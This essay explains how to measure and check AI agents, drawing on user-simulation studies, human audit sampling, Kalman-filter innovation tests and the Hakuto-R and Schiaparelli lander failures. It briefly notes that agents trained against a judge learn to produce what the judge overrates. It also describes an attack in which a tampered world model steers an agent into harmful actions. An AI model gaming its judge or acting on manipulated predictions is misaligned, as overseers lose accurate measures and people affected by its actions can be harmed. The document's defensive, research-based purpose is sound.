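Developers often test customer-service agents with language models playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on 165 airline and retail tasks, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite, volunteered more details and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

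In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate from 67 to 76%. Simulated success rates were also too low on some tasks and too high on others. On tasks that the agent never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 31% of American participants, while on tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39%. Some of the gap between 0 and 31% may be chance, because they sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs each.

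The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A correction measured on the first group would be wrong for the second, so an owner who needs a figure for each group has to measure people in each.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The owner must also decide what counts as the measurement. People judged 71% of the runs that failed the benchmark's automatic database check to be successes, and a third of the runs that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. The two measures can disagree because customers can't see wrong database entries and the database doesn't record whether they got what they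 wanted.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) finds that the most common failure of simulated users is almost undetectable from the agent's reward. When an agent trains on simulated users, the owner therefore has to check the simulated users' messages directly.

### Which cases to measure

Cases the predictor is sure about seem to need less checking. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that the best sampling rate for a case is proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error there, and that each measured error should be weighted by the inverse of that rate. This is hard to apply because the owner must estimate the size of the error, often from the predictor's own confidence.

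Suppose a judge is sure about 18,000 of 20,000 requests and unsure about 2,000. It is wrong on 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, and about half of all requests were solved. By Li and colleagues' variance formula, 200 checks give these standard errors:

| Checks of sure cases | Checks of unsure cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 182 | 4.8 points |
| 180 | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 152 | 48 | 1.9 points |

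An owner who trusted the judge's confidence might choose the split in the first row. Each check of a case the judge is sure about would then represent 1,000 requests, so a single error would move the estimate by five points. The second row is plain random sampling, and the third is the best possible split. Even the best split puts three quarters of the checks on cases the judge is sure about, because there are so many of them. If none of those cases were checked, their errors would go uncorrected.

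As a remedy, Li and colleagues mix the confidence-based rates with uniform sampling, choosing the mixture from estimates of the actual errors. In a test on American survey data with a poorly trained predictor, sampling by confidence alone did worse than uniform sampling, and the mixture did better than both.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, learn the sampling rates as the human labels come in, while giving every case a minimum chance of being checked. On comparisons between chatbots, they needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with 1,100 for the best earlier method. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, theirs remain valid even if the owner checks the result after every label and stops as soon as it is precise enough. But the researchers assume that the mix of cases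 and the relation between labels and predictions stay fixed.

### When the agent's decisions change the cases

That assumption usually fails in a decision loop. An agent that closes easy requests by itself leaves harder ones for people, and an agent that trains against a judge learns to produce what the judge overrates. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training runs, a correction for the weak judge measured at the start would have been far too small by the end.

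The agent's decisions can also determine which outcomes it sees. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example where every applicant would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which raises the predicted chance of repayment for one type of applicant and lowers it equally for the other. The lender accepts only the first type, 10% of applicants, and sees all of them repay. Retraining on these outcomes pushes the number to its limit, so the model predicts the lowest possible chance of repayment for the other 90%.

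This example is constructed to show the worst case. The proposed remedy is to assume the least favourable plausible outcomes for rejected applicants. In a simulated lending market, this came close to the results with full information. A lender could also accept a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Some may default, but the lender would get measurements that it can't get by reweighting the loans it already accepts.

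How much the sample needs renewing depends on how strongly the predictor affects its own data. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) simulated predictors that shape the data used to retrain them. Repeated retraining approaches a stable point, where the predictor fits the data its own use produces. With strong feedback, a 95% interval based only on the first round of data contained that point 4% of the time. After 20 rounds, each with 10,000 new labels, an interval that treated the last round as a separate study contained it 92% of the time. Allowing for errors inherited from earlier rounds raised this to 97%.

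In a milder case, a program learned when a language model should answer quickly or slowly. First-round intervals contained the stable point 85% of the time. Later intervals contained it 99% of the time, with or without the allowance. Fresh measurements therefore accounted for most of the improvement in both cases.

Once an agent is in use, the software should give every case some chance of being checked, including those the agent would close without asking anyone. It should select the cases to check after the agent has acted, so that the agent can't treat them differently, and record each case's probability of selection. Corrections should use recent checks, and the owner should start a new sample whenever the agent, the judge or the mix of cases changes.

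Even a small random sample can reveal a widespread failure. Re-reading ten of the invoice agent's 500 entries, chosen at random at the end of the run, would have cost $1. Only 211 of the invoices had posted, so the chance that all ten checks would have missed the failure is about 0.02%. But if only five of the 500 entries had been missing, ten checks would have had only about a 10% chance of finding any of them.

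## Compare predictions with measurements and decide which to believe

An audit can show that 289 entries are missing, but only after the agent has finished. An agent that gets even occasional measurements can notice trouble while it works by comparing each one with its predicted value. Control engineers have a standard test for this, which shows that a prediction and a measurement disagree but not which is wrong. Two spacecraft crashed partly because their designers had decided in advance which to believe.

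### The innovation test

The size of a normal innovation depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. The test therefore divides the squared innovation by its predicted variance:

$$\epsilon = \frac{(o-\hat{o})^2}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the prediction's error and $R$ is the variance of the measurement's error. If the filter's model is right and the errors are normally distributed, $\epsilon$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. When a sensor measures two quantities at once, the 5% threshold is 5.99.

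The Kalman filter placed the car at 1,000 metres with a standard error of 10 metres, and the satellite fix has a standard error of 5 metres, so the innovation has a predicted variance of 125. A fix at 1,012 metres has a squared innovation of 144, which is 1.15 times the variance, and passes. A fix at 1,030 metres has a squared innovation of 900, which is 7.2 times the variance, and fails. A fix passes if it is within about 22 metres of the prediction.

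One valid measurement in 20 also fails the test, so a car that takes a fix every second will have about three false alarms a minute. Raising the threshold to 10.83 cuts these to one in 1,000 fixes, but the test then misses more real errors. A fix can also fail because it is late. At 30 metres per second, a fix that arrives one second late is 30 metres out unless the software corrects for the delay. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that software can reject accurate measurements for this reason. A software agent has the same problem when a tool result describes the files as they were before the agent's last edit, so it should check that the prediction and the result refer to the same time before comparing their values.

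*Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out that the test doesn't require the true position. An agent can therefore run it on every measurement it receives.

### Errors that single tests miss

If the filter's model is right, its innovations average zero and are independent of one another. Suppose ten fixes in a row put the car 12 metres ahead of its predicted position. Each fix passes the test on its own, with a score of 1.15. But if the model were right, the chance of ten innovations sharing a sign would be 1 in 512, and their average would have a variance of 12.5. Testing the average gives 144/12.5, or 11.5, far above the threshold. Something is shifting every prediction the same way, perhaps a wheel sensor set for the wrong tyre size.

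A bias as large as one standard deviation of the innovation makes a single test fail 17% of the time. In a short run, that is hard to distinguish from the 5% expected without bias. A test on the average of ten innovations detects the bias about 89% of the time.

An engineer should also average $\epsilon$ itself over many steps. The average should be close to 1 for one measured quantity. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), a higher average means the filter understates its uncertainty or its estimates are biased, and a lower average means it overstates its uncertainty.

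This average is misleading if the software has already discarded the measurements that failed the test. Or (2025) calculates the size of the effect in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*. With a threshold of 3.84 and one measured quantity, the accepted innovations have only 76% of the true variance, even when the filter is perfect. If an engineer lowers the assumed variance to match, the test becomes stricter and rejects 8.8% of valid measurements instead of 5%. Repeating the adjustment would eventually raise this to about 18%. Dividing the average by 0.76 before comparing it with 1 corrects the error. In Or's tracking simulation, the filter stayed close to the true noise level only when it was tuned with such a correction.

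### Filter divergence

A filter whose stated uncertainty is too low gives new measurements too little weight. Suppose a filter estimates the water level in a tank from readings that each have a standard error of 5 centimetres, and its designer assumes the level is constant. The estimate is then the average of all readings so far. The hundredth reading gets a weight of 1%, and the estimate's stated standard error is 0.5 centimetres. If the level is really rising by 1 centimetre per reading, the estimate is by then about 50 centimetres too low. Engineers use the term filter divergence for cases like this, where the actual error grows while the stated uncertainty shrinks.

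The sensor is working properly, so rejecting its measurements makes the estimate worse. If the software discards every reading that fails the test, it starts discarding most of them after about 20, when the gap reaches 10 centimetres. The estimate then hardly changes, and after 100 readings it is about 90 centimetres too low.

*Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), describes how a spacecraft's navigation filter can become overconfident. When the filter has a poor estimate and receives very precise measurements, its approximations can make its stated uncertainty fall faster than its actual error. The filter then begins to ignore new measurements, even when they differ greatly from its predictions. NASA's remedy, which flew on the Space Shuttle and Artemis I, is to give those precise measurements less weight than the standard formula does. This keeps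 the stated uncertainty from falling too fast, so later measurements still affect the estimate.

The handbook also recommends a way to reset the stated uncertainty without changing the estimate. In the tank example, raising the stated standard error to 100 centimetres would give the next reading a weight of 99.8%, and the estimate would jump almost to the true level. The estimate would drift away again unless somebody also corrected the assumption that the level is constant.

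### A correct altimeter and a wrong estimate

On 26 April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. According to ispace (2023), the lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres. On the way to the landing site it crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the crater as Atlas and notes that the laser rangefinder had measured the change correctly.

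The measured altitude now differed from the lander's own estimate by more than the designers had allowed for. The software classified the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the altimeter's data from then on. The designers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke.

The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. At that speed, the rest of the descent would have taken well over an hour. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

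ispace traced the error partly to a change of landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. The company had run many landing simulations, but they didn't adequately cover the terrain on the new route. A map of that terrain would have predicted the jump in altitude. The lander also had evidence against its estimate at the end, because a craft that has reached the ground doesn't keep descending.

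Altimeters can fail too, so software should not always rely on them. ispace's second lander also crashed, in June 2025, and ispace (2025) blamed the rangefinder's hardware. Valid altitude measurements came too late for the craft to slow down. According to *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025), the company said that its software changes after the first crash had worked.

### A wrong gyroscope reading and a correct radar

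The European Space Agency lost its test lander Schiaparelli on Mars on 19 October 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, reports what the agency's inquiry found:

1. When the parachute opened, the craft swung faster than its gyroscope could measure. The gyroscope's reading hit its maximum, and it raised a warning flag.
2. While the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the craft was turning at the maximum rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth. The estimate of its orientation ended up about 165 degrees wrong, which meant nearly upside down.
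3. The radar altimeter switched on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres would become an altitude of −3.6 kilometres.
4. The software compared the radar with its own estimate, and the check failed for more than five seconds. It then used the radar anyway, because the craft couldn't land without it, and kept the wrong orientation.
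5. At a negative altitude, the conditions for landing were met. The software released the parachute and switched off the thrusters after 3 seconds, when ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* says they should have fired for 30. The craft fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

A very rough prediction would have exposed the error, because a craft hanging from a parachute is close to upright. The inquiry lists other checks the software lacked. An altitude can't be negative, and it can't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. An upside-down craft also wouldn't have received radar echoes from the surface. The inquiry board believed the craft might still have landed after the gyroscope error, for instance by working out its tilt from the radar.

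### When to reject a measurement

The designers of both landers had prepared for a faulty altimeter but not for a faulty estimate. Schiaparelli's software detected the disagreement, but it had no way to treat its orientation estimate as possibly wrong.

Software can safely reject a physically impossible value, such as Schiaparelli's altitude, although it still has to find out which input produced it. A value that is only unexpected, such as Hakuto-R's altitude, needs more evidence. Rejecting every sudden jump might have helped Schiaparelli, but it led to the loss of Hakuto-R, where the jump was real.

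Repeated measurements supply some of that evidence. Suppose a sensor produces an isolated wild reading once in 1,000 readings. Suppose also that a lasting sensor failure and a lasting error in the prediction each begin once in 10,000. The probabilities then change as follows:

| Explanation | After one disagreement | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated wild reading | 83% | 0.5% |
| Lasting sensor failure | 8% | 50% |
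| Wrong prediction | 8% | 50% |

When a reading disagrees with a prediction, the agent can reasonably set the reading aside and take another. If the second reading also disagrees, a one-off bad reading is no longer a plausible explanation, and the agent has as much reason to doubt the prediction as the sensor. More readings from the same sensor can't show which is wrong, because the disagreement would continue in either case.

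An agent should permanently reject a measurement only with independent support, such as a second sensor, a map or a physical limit. It should also treat every rejection as evidence that the predictor may be wrong. After a few rejections in a row, it should stop using the prediction to judge the sensor.

The support has to be independent. Carpenter and D'Souza warn against feeding one filter's output into another as if it were a raw measurement. The first filter's errors persist from step to step, so the second filter repeatedly counts the same error as new evidence. An agent that reads another agent's summary every few minutes can make the same mistake.

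Rejecting a measurement should also be reversible. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends a command that lets operators override the automatic test, and suggests three settings for each type of measurement: use it if it passes, ignore it, or use it regardless. A software agent should likewise keep rejected results in the log, where a person or a later check can restore them.

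### Agents that write down what they expect

A language-model agent can use the same method if it records a prediction before it acts. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this and learns from the differences between its predictions and what it observes. It learns by changing a list of rules about the environment, while the language model stays the same. Each rule gives the observable result of an action under a particular condition.

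A surprising result leads the agent to propose a rule but doesn't prove it. The agent may use the rule to make decisions only after the rule has held in separate tests, in different episodes and with different objects. Before running an experiment, the agent decides which results would support the rule and which would contradict it. If the required condition never occurred, the test is inconclusive. When the agent finds counterexamples, it first narrows the rule and then suspends it, and it retires the rule if no supporting evidence is left.

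One simulated household task was to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. An agent with fixed predictions expected the cooling command to work from across the kitchen. The command returned "Nothing happens", and the agent did not recover within its limit of 50 decisions. The learning agent had a rule, formed with bread and confirmed with lettuce, that cooling works only at the open fridge. It finished the task in ten decisions.

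Across 134 such tasks, learned rules raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. The gains fell to 11 and 22 percentage points when the agents with and without rules both had a memory of earlier actions and results. Rules and memory seem to supply some of the same information.

An experiment in a grid world tested whether the agent would give up a rule that had stopped being true. A locked door opened with a blue key for 20 episodes and then, without warning, only with a green one. After failures, the agent dropped the old rule and experimented until it had confirmed a new one. In some versions, the agent also had to discover other unusual requirements, such as closing the door before lifting a box. On new test runs of these versions, the learning agent solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the agent with fixed predictions.

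Wang and colleagues' agent needed to run experiments as well as notice mismatches. WorldEvolver, an earlier system, also updates its knowledge when predictions fail, but it solved at most 27% of episodes in any version of the grid world. When Wang and colleagues removed the experiments, their agent did no better than the agent with fixed predictions, because the important rules never gained enough support.

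The agent also discovered numerical laws. In a simulated laboratory, it had to work out how a crystal's properties determine the right reactor setting. It tested competing formulas and committed to a prediction before trying a new crystal. It completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while three other agents completed none.

These environments are simulated and mostly predictable. Wang and colleagues note that where results vary by chance, an agent needs statistical tests instead of simple counts. For example, if the invoice agent expects each posting to succeed with a probability of 99%, a single failure gives $\epsilon = 0.99^2/(0.99 \times 0.01) = 99$, so every failure would raise an alarm. Testing postings in groups works better. In 500 postings, the agent should expect about five failures, and 12 or more would occur only about 0.5% of the time. Three failures in a row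 have a probability of one in a million if they are independent. The locked accounting period would have produced three in a row by invoice 214, provided the agent read the ledger after each posting.

### When somebody can influence the predictor

The innovation test assumes that errors arise by chance. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) shows that this assumption can fail for a world model. An attacker who can influence the model's predictions can steer an agent that relies on them, including into harmful actions. Good average accuracy offers little protection, because the attacker can choose which predictions are wrong.

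If an action is irreversible, comparing its predicted and measured results afterwards is too late, so a prediction should never be the only reason to allow it. That decision needs a measurement, a fixed rule or a person's approval. The evidence used to check a prediction should also come from a source that an attacker who alters the prediction can't also alter. Otherwise, the prediction and the evidence may both be false and still agree.

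### What to do after a failed comparison

The owner should decide in advance how the agent responds, and the software should enforce it. The response can become stricter as the disagreement continues:

1. **Measure more often.** After one failed test, the agent takes another measurement before any action that depends on the disputed value. It keeps measuring at short intervals until several results in a row agree with its predictions.
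2. **Act more cautiously.** If the disagreement continues, the software raises the stated uncertainty and allows only small or reversible actions. A car can halve its speed, which halves the distance it covers before the next fix. The extra measurements continue meanwhile.
3. **Stop at the last verified state.** If no independent source settles the question, the agent stops acting and returns to the last point at which a measurement confirmed its notes.

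The third response requires a saved record. NASA recommends that spacecraft keep a backup estimate that no measurement has altered since it was set, so the filter can restart from it. A software agent can save its notes each time a check passes. But restoring the notes doesn't undo what the agent has done since then. If the invoice agent last checked its ledger after invoice 200, it has to re-read everything after that entry before it posts again. Otherwise it would post invoices 201 to 211 twice.

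Some agents can't stop. A hovering lander burns fuel, and a car can't safely park in the middle of a tunnel. Tolker-Nielsen recommends that landers have backup modes that use whatever sensors still work, even if the landing is less precise. Designers have to build and test these modes before the agent starts, because Schiaparelli had only about 40 seconds between the failed consistency check and the impact.
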